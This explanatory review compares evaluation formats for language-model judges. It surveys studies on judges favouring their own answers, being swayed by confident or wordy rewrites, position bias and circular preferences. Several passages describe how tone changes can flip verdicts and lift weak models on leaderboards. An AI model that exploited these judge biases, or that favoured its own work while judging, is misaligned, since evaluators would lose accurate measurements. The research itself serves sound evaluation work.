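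The pairwise judge in this example is still the less fair of the two. If a tie is worth half a win, the rubric judge gives each group the equivalent of 50 undeserved wins, while the pairwise judge gives its own answers 60 and the unrelated model's answers 50. The rubric judge may favour its own answers just as much, but its verdicts cannot reveal it. This could explain part of the gap between formats on IFEval, since most overestimations in single-criterion scoring were ties.

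Strong position bias, by contrast, can make a judge's self-preference look smaller than it is. Position bias produces ties, which raise the overestimation rate for every generator and pull the ratio towards 1.

The published error counts behind the ratios cover only single-criterion scoring, so it is unclear which format produces the fewest errors on IFEval. A separate test in the study shows that a judge's error rate can fall while its ratio rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% with a low level of reasoning before each verdict, which halved its error rate, but its criterion-based ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. The confidence intervals overlap (0.64 to 1.32 and 1.15 to 2.08), so the true rise may be smaller. GPT-5's ratio varied between 1.47 and 1.71 across its settings with no steady trend.

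Chen, Wei and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that long reasoning before a verdict reduces harmful self-preference. Their harmful rate leaves out the judge's errors on other models' answers, which the ratio includes. If reasoning removes many errors on other models' answers and fewer on the judge's own, the harmful rate falls while the ratio rises. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, so this may explain only part of the difference.

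### What IFEval leaves out

The similarity between direct assessment and rubric-based scoring is partly a result of the experiment's design. IFEval has 834 criteria for 541 prompts, so 293 are left after counting one per prompt. Those 293 can belong to at most 293 prompts, so at least 248 prompts have exactly one criterion. For these prompts, a direct-assessment judge choosing between "0/1" and "1/1" is answering the same question as a rubric judge choosing between no and yes.

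Direct assessment is also narrower in this experiment than usual, because the judge reports how many of the listed requirements an answer meets. If it reports "3/3" for an answer that breaks a rule against commas, it has made a specific false claim, whereas a judge rating overall quality from 1 to 10 can add a point without giving a reason. The experiment holds the criteria constant to isolate the form of the verdict, and it provides little evidence on whether holistic ratings resist self-preference as well as rubrics do.

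The gap between formats could also be larger or smaller on other benchmarks, because a judge might favour its own style more strongly when style is relevant to the task. Style is much more relevant to giving advice or writing a travel blog post than to following formatting instructions like IFEval's. The same judges' ratios under rubric-based scoring vary a good deal between benchmarks, which is another reason not to treat the IFEval result as typical.

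### Self-preference in ratings

Studies that use only direct assessment can show whether judges still favour their own answers when the prompt contains no rival answer. *Play Favorites* tested nine judges released by 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, on their answers to 596 questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the judges used the same scales.

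The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's rating from the human one. In slightly simplified notation, judge $j$'s rating of an answer on quality $d$ is

$$\text{rating}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j\,\text{human}+\gamma_j\,\text{own}+\lambda\,\text{related}+\eta_d+\varepsilon$$

Here "human" is the average human rating, "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "related" does the same for other models in the judge's family. The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows the human ratings, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between qualities. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference after accounting for the other terms. Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If humans rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its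 own.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than they deserved, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models. Most judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, but the summarisation datasets were older, and the judges may have seen them in training.

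The bias was small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount, so the bias could still affect which of them ranked first.

Errors in the human ratings could explain part of the pattern. When those ratings are noisy, a regression that uses them to adjust for answer quality adjusts too little. A strong model that correctly rates its own answers highly then appears to overrate them, and a weak model appears to underrate them. Llama 3 8B was among the weakest models in the study, so its negative result fits this explanation, but the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo fits less well. The main findings also held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with ratings from model families that they had removed from the analysis. There is therefore good evidence that some judges favour themselves in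 direct assessment, though the exact size of the bias is less certain.

### Newer judges, and the effect of a label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) tested ten judges, eight of them released that year, on sets of story ingredients that the models had chosen. Each model picked 20 ingredients from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The ingredients were ready-made sentences describing an event, style, character or setting, so the sets didn't contain any model's own writing style. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

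The judges then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower.

Most of the positive gaps seem to reflect quality. For example, nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's selections among the best. After a regression adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, the remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It was 0.003 points without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly everything the same few scores. A judge like that overrates its own weak selections, but it also overrates other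 models' weak selections, which is closer to leniency than to self-preference.

Individual judges can be biased even if the average bias is zero. When the researchers let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated. If the judges' biases followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of judges would overrate or underrate their own selections by more than half a point. The method also uses the judges' collective opinion as its standard of quality, so it cannot detect a preference they all share.

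In the second experiment, the researchers matched selections that a judge had rated almost equally and showed them to the judge again, one at a time, labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "your own selection" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the true source had no detectable effect.

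All ten judges gave higher scores under their own label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered their scores for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores for their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. The effect was smaller when the judges rated research proposals from 1 to 10, at 0.20 points for overall quality. It reversed for feasibility, where proposals under the judge's own label scored 0.12 points lower.

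An evaluator can avoid this problem in any format by not naming the authors in the prompt. The blind result is more relevant to ordinary evaluations, but it comes from lists of ready-made sentences. If judges favour their own answers because of how they are written, the study would not detect that preference, since the judges did not write the sentences.

### Why separate studies cannot rank the formats

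Two of the studies with judges from 2026 seem to support the IFEval result. Ansari and colleagues showed judges eight medical answers at once, and each judge ranked its own 1.22 places higher than outside judges did. The blind ratings of story selections, made one at a time, showed no self-preference on average. A reader could conclude that comparing answers creates the bias and that rating them separately removes it.

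The comparison is unreliable because the studies differ in almost everything, not only format. The medical answers contained a lot of recognisable prose, while the story selections contained none. Most of the judges were different models, and each study adjusted for quality differently. Any of these differences could produce the contrast even if the format had no effect.

The results are also hard to compare because they use different units. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate in pairwise comparison than humans did, while *Play Favorites* found a bias of about 0.02 in direct assessment. The effect of a 0.02 bias on a win rate depends on how far apart the answers' scores are. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and the difference between their scores on a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding 0.02 to one model's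 scores raises its win rate from 50% to about 66%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it raises the win rate only to about 54%. The bias in ratings could therefore be larger or smaller than the bias in GPT-4's pairwise verdicts.

The IFEval experiment avoided these problems by giving the same judges the same answers in every format. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of it with that year's frontier models.

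## Does pairwise comparison also make judges easier to sway by style, length and order?

Seeing two answers together might also strengthen biases other than self-preference. Style seems to sway judges more in pairwise comparison than in direct assessment, though the best evidence comes from judges released in 2024 or earlier. The effect is clearest when the worse answer looks better. But on ordinary answers, pairwise verdicts often agree with human verdicts more closely than separate scores do. Direct assessment avoids bias towards the first of two answers, because the judge sees only one at a time.

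### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested how often a change of tone makes a judge prefer an answer it had rejected. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers written by six models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to change only the tone and leave any factual errors in place. The judge then evaluated the pair again. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the rewritten answer won.

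Two Llama and two Qwen models judged the answers in both formats. In direct assessment, they scored each answer from 1 to 7. In pairwise comparison, they compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results to offset position bias.

| Judge | Pairwise: confident | Pairwise: wordy | Pairwise: flattering | Pairwise: average | Direct assessment: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
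| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% | 35.5% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, a rewrite flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. The pairwise rate was more than three times the separate-scoring rate for every judge. Larger models did not consistently flip less often. Llama 3.3 70B flipped more often than its 3B relative, while the smaller Qwen model flipped more often than the larger one.

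Not every flip is a mistake, because MT-Bench's questions are open-ended and a reader may reasonably prefer a travel blog post written in a confident tone. For the wordy version, o3-mini was told to use technical vocabulary and the style of a domain expert, and some of the original answers came from weak models. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some answers may have won because o3-mini writes better than Alpaca-13B. Both formats were tested on the same kinds of rewrite, but a pairwise judge may have detected real improvements that a judge scoring each answer separately missed.

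The measure also doesn't count losses that become ties, and these judges gave ties far more often in direct assessment. So the 9% may understate how much the rewrites changed the scores.

### Confident answers that break the rules

A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues avoids the question of whether confidence is a merit, because the judges had to assess only formatting. They simplified IFEval to 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting instructions. For each request, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or three. The prompts in both evaluation formats told the judges not to let length influence the result.

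Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could usually identify the better answer in both pairwise comparison and direct assessment, especially when the worse answer broke several instructions. The researchers then gave only the worse answers a confident tone. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, most of all when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while accuracy in direct assessment stayed about the same. This is better evidence of bias than the MT-Bench flips, because a program had already determined which answer was better.

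Making answers sound more confident can also change a leaderboard. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the researchers ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo rating, which chess uses to rank players from wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, sound more confident and computed the ratings again. All three climbed considerably in pairwise comparison, while the ranking from direct assessment changed less.

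That ranking was hard to manipulate but may still have been wrong. Its three lowest models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the strongest of the six by most other accounts. The lowest models also differed between the two formats before the edits, so the edits did not affect the same answers in both.

### Answers that look good but miss the instruction

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the formats on answers that mislead by their content as well as their tone. They used the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists uses in medicine, finance and transport,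 which gives more information but not the single example the user asked for.

For comparison, the researchers also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | LLMBar, direct assessment | LLMBar, pairwise | MT-Bench, direct assessment | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
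| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On LLMBar, all four judges do better when they score the answers separately. GPT-3.5's pairwise result is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it favored the misleading answers. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, shows a similar gap, with 48.9% in direct assessment and 39.2% in pairwise comparison.

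Pairwise comparison's disadvantage on these items narrows as the judges improve, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the group. Those 2 points amount to 6 pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, every judge did better with pairwise comparison than with direct assessment. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, at 17 points, but ties probably inflated it. The judges gave whole-number scores on this benchmark, so two good answers could easily get the same score, which counted as an error if the human had preferred one of them. This might explain why GPT-4o did so much worse in direct assessment than GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

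On LLMBar, which has no ties, the researchers used a finer score that rarely came out equal for two answers. They multiplied each possible score by the probability that the judge assigned to it and added the results. They did the same on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, another benchmark without ties. Pairwise comparison still did better for all four judges, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 and less than 4 for GPT-4o. Its advantage on ordinary answers therefore seems real, but smaller than the MT-Bench figures suggest.

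The two studies are compatible. A side-by-side view helps a judge notice differences, and in ordinary pairs many of those differences reflect quality. In LLMBar and the rule-breaking test, the most noticeable difference points to the wrong answer. An evaluator who expects generators to optimise for the judge's approval should give more weight to tests like these.

### Do newer judges still fall for style?

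Jeong and colleagues published their study in November 2025, but it used much older judges, as did the flip-rate experiment. Tests from 2026 suggest that elaborate wording sways strong judges less than it used to. Most of these tests use only pairwise comparison, so they cannot show whether the difference between formats has also shrunk.

The most informative is by Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, who tested fifteen judges on factual answers assembled from true and false statements. Some answers also contained authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Because the researchers controlled the number of true statements, they knew which answers were best. They described each verdict with this model:

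$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma\big(q_1-q_2+c\,(x_1-x_2)+\kappa\big)$$

Here $q$ is an answer's quality, and $x$ is 1 if the answer contains the extra clauses and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $c$ measures how strongly the judge favours the extra clauses, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly it favours the answer shown first. If two answers are otherwise equal, a coefficient of 1 raises the favoured answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

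| Judge | Pull of elaboration ($c$) | Pull of first position ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | −0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 |

Elaboration had little effect on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both still strongly favoured the first answer. The Opus result comes from one set of 30 answers, and the GPT-5.1 result comes from three sets. The exact size of $c$ depends partly on the statistical assumptions, so its values are best used to compare judges.

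The effect of length depends on the kind of text added and on the items being judged. In a separate test with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, compared with 13% for humans. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 55% and humans in 56%.

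This may help to explain an apparently conflicting result from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). In *Reliability without Validity*, they found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary answers vary in both useful detail and padding, so the correlation can be close to zero even if a judge would favor padding in a controlled test. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result comes from a single prompt.

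*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a difference between formats similar to the one in the text experiments, but with judges of recorded speech. All the pairwise judges preferred a clip when it was made 6 decibels louder, while separate scores often showed no such preference. One judge, UniSRM, gave padded clips almost the same scores as the originals but strongly preferred the originals in direct comparisons. A steady score may mean that the judge ignored the irrelevant feature, or that the scale was too coarse to show its effect.

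An answer's language can also influence a judge. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate when the English answer was correct, which indicates a bias towards English. Earlier studies found that judges scoring answers separately also give lower scores to those in languages with less training data, so direct assessment does not remove this bias.

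### How often does order change the verdict?

Norman and colleagues measured position bias in pairwise comparison by having 17 judges evaluate pairs in both orders in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each have an objectively correct verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
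| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

GPT-4 changed 35% of its verdicts in Zheng and colleagues' test, but the answers in that test were unusually similar, so the figure is not directly comparable with newer results. The best judges now change very few verdicts on standard benchmarks. The researchers who ran those benchmarks switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, and the results might differ with full reasoning.

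Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen3 8B was the most consistent of the 17 judges across repeated runs, but it changed more verdicts than any other judge on MT-Bench when the order of the two answers was swapped.

Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. Qwen3 8B has the highest score, 19.2 points. But if 18.9% of its verdicts changed and every change favoured the same position, the score would be only about 9.5 points. Ties could account for the rest, because they lower the first answer's share of wins without favouring the second. The share of changed verdicts is therefore easier to interpret.

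Position bias can be much worse when answers are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position after the two answers were swapped. GPT-4o-mini did this on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 on 55.6% of pairs in another. A low rate on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle long reports.

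The direction of position bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no position preference on the factual answers in Xu and colleagues' study. When it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little position preference in either study. To know how a judge behaves, an evaluator has to test it on the material it will judge.

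Most verdict changes after swapping the order of two answers occur when the answers are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026) showed this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* with six small judges, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the pairs furthest apart and 66% of the closest pairs.

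Changed verdicts on close pairs do limited damage to an overall ranking. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the six judges and both datasets, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking quality much more reliably than overall consistency did. These results are less reassuring for a leaderboard of the strongest models, where most pairs may be close.

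### What judging both orders removes

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice with the answers swapped. In Xu and colleagues' model, the judge's leaning towards answer A, in log-odds, is

$$q_A-q_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)+\kappa$$

when A comes first and

$$q_A-q_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)-\kappa$$

when A comes second. The average of the two no longer contains $\kappa$, so a constant preference for one position cancels out. The term for elaboration is the same in both orders and stays.

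Many evaluators see only the judge's verdict, not its probability. Suppose A is better by 0.5 in log-odds and the judge has a pull of 1.36 towards the first answer, the value for Claude Opus 4.8. The judge favours A by 1.86 when A comes first and B by 0.86 when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, so the evaluator records a tie. Swapping the order has prevented a wrong win for B but has not recovered the correct win for A. Averaging the log-odds would recover it, because the average favours A by 0.5. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because they could not obtain the probabilities.

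Bias can remain large even when judges see both orders. In the MT-Bench rewriting experiment, about 35% of pairwise verdicts still flipped under this setup. When Xu and colleagues used a majority vote over both orders to find the five best answers out of 30, biased judges found 61% of them, the same as without the vote.

Collecting more comparisons between different answers cannot show whether a judge likes elaboration for its own sake or because the elaborated answers are better. If every elaborated answer were better by some amount $\delta$ and the judge's bias toward elaboration were smaller by $\delta$, the model would predict the same verdicts. A test that separates the two explanations has to present the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, or use a reference verdict that does not depend on the judge.

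### Preferences that go round in a circle

A judge's pairwise preferences can also be intransitive, as when it prefers answer A to B and B to C, but C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts, so a model's position on a leaderboard may depend on which models it is compared with.

Tripathi and colleagues looked for intransitivity, where a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C but not A to C. They used UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several answers each, and varied the order of the answers. Llama 3 8B was intransitive in 10.8% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%. When the criterion was how well the answers followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. These figures can include cases in which the judge called A and C a tie, so they may overstate how often it preferred C to A.

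The more recent test by Brocai and Becker separates the two. When they treated contradictory verdicts in the two orders as ties, full circles made up 0.0% of the groups of three for every judge. Most of the inconsistencies they found were milder, with the judge tying A with B and B with C but not A with C. That can be reasonable if each neighbouring pair is too close to call but the gap between A and C is large enough to notice.

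Intransitivity and position bias thus seem to arise largely from the same closely matched pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also supports this, since GPT-4-Turbo's preferences became less transitive when the compared models were more similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo's however similar the models were.

Direct assessment cannot produce circular preferences, because scores can always be put in order. A judge shown more than two answers at once also gives a single ranking, but how it ranks any two of them can depend on which others are present. When Tripathi and colleagues kept answers A and B but replaced answer C, Llama 3 70B reversed its preference between A and B in 7.1% of cases when C was shown last and in 13.5% when C was shown first.

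## Why would comparing answers side by side enlarge a bias?

There are three likely explanations, and more than one could be true. Comparison may reveal a bias that coarse scores hide, it may make a judge give more weight to superficial differences, or it may help a judge recognise its own answer. The second has the most direct evidence, but that evidence concerns style rather than self-preference and comes mainly from older judge models. The existing experiments on self-preference cannot distinguish between these explanations.

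### A small bias that rounding hides

Suppose two answers are equally good, but a judge that makes no random errors rates the one it wrote 0.2 points higher. If it has to choose between them, it picks its own answer every time.

Suppose the judge scores each answer separately in whole numbers. If it values the other answer at 7.1 and its own at 7.3, both scores round to 7. The scores differ only when a rounding boundary falls between the two values, as with 7.4 and 7.6. If true quality is spread evenly between whole numbers, this happens in 20% of cases, and the other 80% are ties. The judge's own answer scores a full point higher in that 20%, so its average advantage is still 0.2 points.

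The bias is the same in both formats, but the judge's own answer wins 100% of the choices and only 20% of the scored pairs. The win rate in forced choices is also a poor measure of the bias's size, since an advantage of 0.01 points would win every time. Random error makes the result less extreme. If the difference the judge perceives between the answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, its own answer wins about 58% of the choices.

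Rounding scores to whole numbers also makes flips rare. Suppose a losing answer scored 6, the winner scored 7, and a more confident tone adds 0.2 points to the judge's opinion of the loser. That can raise the loser's score to 7 at most, which produces a tie. To win, the loser would need an 8, which requires a gain of more than a full point. In a forced choice, the same 0.2 points reverse the result whenever the loser was less than 0.2 points behind. Flip rates can therefore differ greatly even if the tone affects the judge's opinion equally in both formats.

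The self-preference ratio also depends on rounding. Suppose the worse answer in each pair is between 0 and 1 point behind, with all gaps equally likely, and the judge adds 0.2 points to its own answers. In a random 10% of pairs, the judge also misses the worse answer's flaw completely and overrates that answer, whoever wrote it.

| Format | Own losing answers overestimated | Unrelated losing answers overestimated | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
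|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 28% | 10% | 18 | 2.8 |
| Whole-number scores | 71% | 55% | 16 | 1.3 |

The gap is similar in both formats, but the ratio is more than twice as large in forced choices, because the ties that rounding produces raise both rates. This could explain some of the difference Pombal and colleagues found between formats on IFEval, where the direct-assessment judge could only return fractions such as "2/3".

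### How often do judges call a tie?

Tripathi and colleagues measured how often judges call a tie between two answers of equal quality. For their formatting test, they started with answers that followed every instruction and used GPT-4 to make them sound more confident, wordier or more flattering without breaking the instructions. One plain answer describes the Arctic as extremely cold for most of the year, and the confident version adds that it is "no place for the faint of heart". Only the formatting counted, and both versions followed the instructions, so a tie was the correct verdict.

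| Judge | Ties in pairwise comparison | Ties with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The pairwise prompt explicitly allowed a tie, but the judges still picked a winner in more than 90% of cases and tended to favour the rewritten answers.

These results fit the idea that separate scores hide small preferences. Rounding may not be the only cause, because both answers followed every instruction and a judge could reasonably give each the top score of 7. If it does, a confident tone cannot raise the score further, and even averaging over many answers would not reveal the bias.

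Tripathi and colleagues don't make clear how they counted ties. They define a tie as two identical scores, but they also describe the scores as probability-weighted averages, like the finer scores used on LLMBar. Two such averages, say 6.93 and 6.91, would almost never be identical. Tie rates above 84% therefore suggest they rounded the averages or used only the most likely score, but they give no rule for either.

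The meaning of the 9% flip rate for separate scores depends on whether the researchers rounded the scores before comparing them. If they did, rounding may have hidden much of the effect of tone. If they compared the unrounded averages, even a small effect could have changed the winner, so the low flip rate would be good evidence that tone had less influence when the judge saw one answer at a time.

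### Comparison can change the judge's opinion

Rounding can turn a difference between two scores into a tie, but it cannot reverse the order. If one answer scores 7 and another scores 6, the first was also ahead before rounding. So if a judge assessed each answer the same way in both formats, then, apart from random error, it would pick the better answer in a side-by-side comparison whenever it had scored that answer higher separately.

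Two earlier results contradict this. When Tripathi and colleagues made rule-breaking answers sound confident, pairwise accuracy fell sharply while the accuracy of separate scores held steady. Jeong and colleagues used fine-grained scores that rarely tied, and separate scoring still did better than comparison on LLMBar's misleading answers. So seeing the answers together changes how at least some judges evaluate them. In Xu and colleagues' model of a verdict, the coefficient for elaboration would then be larger in comparison than in separate scoring. The evidence is weaker for strong judges, because GPT-4o's difference on LLMBar was small enough to be due to chance.

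Jeong and colleagues asked a pairwise judge to describe each answer's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. Two of the researchers read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly identified the flaws in the worse answer. Describing the answers first raised the judge's accuracy only from 36% to 40%, compared with 52% when it scored each answer separately. These figures match those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

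The 64 explanations suggest that the judge often identifies a flaw but gives it too little weight. In one example, which asked for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence, the judge described the worse headline as slightly exaggerated and a little informal, then chose it. But these criticisms are mild, and the judge criticised the better headline too, so its verdict does not contradict its explanation. The analysis also doesn't include explanations for wrong verdicts from separate scoring, which might be just as accurate. And a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

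Another of their experiments is more informative. In one version, the judge saw both answers while writing a separate analysis of each. In the other, it analysed each answer without seeing the rival, then compared the two with both analyses available. Analysing each answer without seeing the other raised accuracy on LLMBar from 38% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 69% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored 86% either way. The final verdict was a comparison in both versions, so rounding cannot explain the improvement. For the weaker judges, seeing the rival answer seems to have made the analysis worse.

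### What happens when people compare?

Jeong and colleagues relate their result to psychological research from the 1970s, which found that people use only part of the available information when a choice is complex. Research on joint and separate evaluation is a more direct parallel, since it tests whether people value things differently when they see them together than when they see them separately.

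In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two used dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is easy to judge by itself, but it is hard to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison.

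Here, comparison gave more weight to the feature that matters most in a dictionary. The research therefore suggests that comparison gives more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, whether those features are useful or irrelevant. This would fit the mixed results for language models, where pairwise comparison does better on ordinary answers and worse on misleading ones, though language models may not judge as people do.

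### Does a rival help a judge recognise its own answer?

Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify and favour its own answer more easily when a rival appears beside it. Such recognition could contribute to self-preference, but it cannot explain every effect of comparison. When Llama and Qwen judges preferred confident answers, GPT-4 or o3-mini had written the confident wording, so the judges had no text of their own to recognise.

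*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on summaries of 1,000 news articles from XSUM (one-sentence summaries) and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail (several short highlights). In the pairwise test, the judge saw its own summary beside one by another model or a human. It had to identify the summary it had written under one prompt and choose the one it preferred under another. The scores below are the judge's average confidence in its own summary over both orders of the pair, with 0.5 meaning no recognition or no preference.

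| Judge | Recognition: XSUM | Recognition: CNN/DailyMail | Preference: XSUM | Preference: CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries and also favoured them most. These scores do not correct for quality, so it may have favoured some of them because they were better.

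In the individual test, the judge saw one summary at a time. It answered yes or no when asked if it had written the summary and, in a separate prompt, rated it from 1 to 5. All three judges recognised their own summaries less well than in the side-by-side test, and only GPT-4 remained clearly better than chance. Its recognition score on XSUM was 0.53 against GPT-3.5, 0.64 against Llama 2 and 0.71 against humans. Llama 2 rated summaries from every source about the same, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of favouring their own.

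GPT-4's recognition scores average about 0.62 in the individual test and 0.67 in the pairwise test, but the two scales differ. The individual score is the judge's confidence that it wrote its own summary, divided by the sum of its confidence for both summaries. Confidences of 2% and 1% give a score of 0.67, while 90% and 80% give 0.53. GPT-4 nearly always answered no when asked if it had written a summary, so its score depends on small differences between low probabilities. The results suggest that comparison helps recognition, but they don't show by how much.

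### Does recognition cause the preference?

The same researchers trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries in pairs from XSUM. On new articles from that dataset, its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference score rose from 0.582 to 0.898. The two scores moved together across many training runs.

The control runs allow another interpretation. After training on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer of two summaries, GPT-3.5 had a recognition score of 0.169 and a preference score of 0.188 on that dataset. It attributed most of its own summaries to someone else and preferred the other summary. Training may have taught it one way of choosing between two summaries, which it then applied to both questions. If so, the scores could move together without recognition causing preference. The researchers call their evidence for a causal link incomplete.

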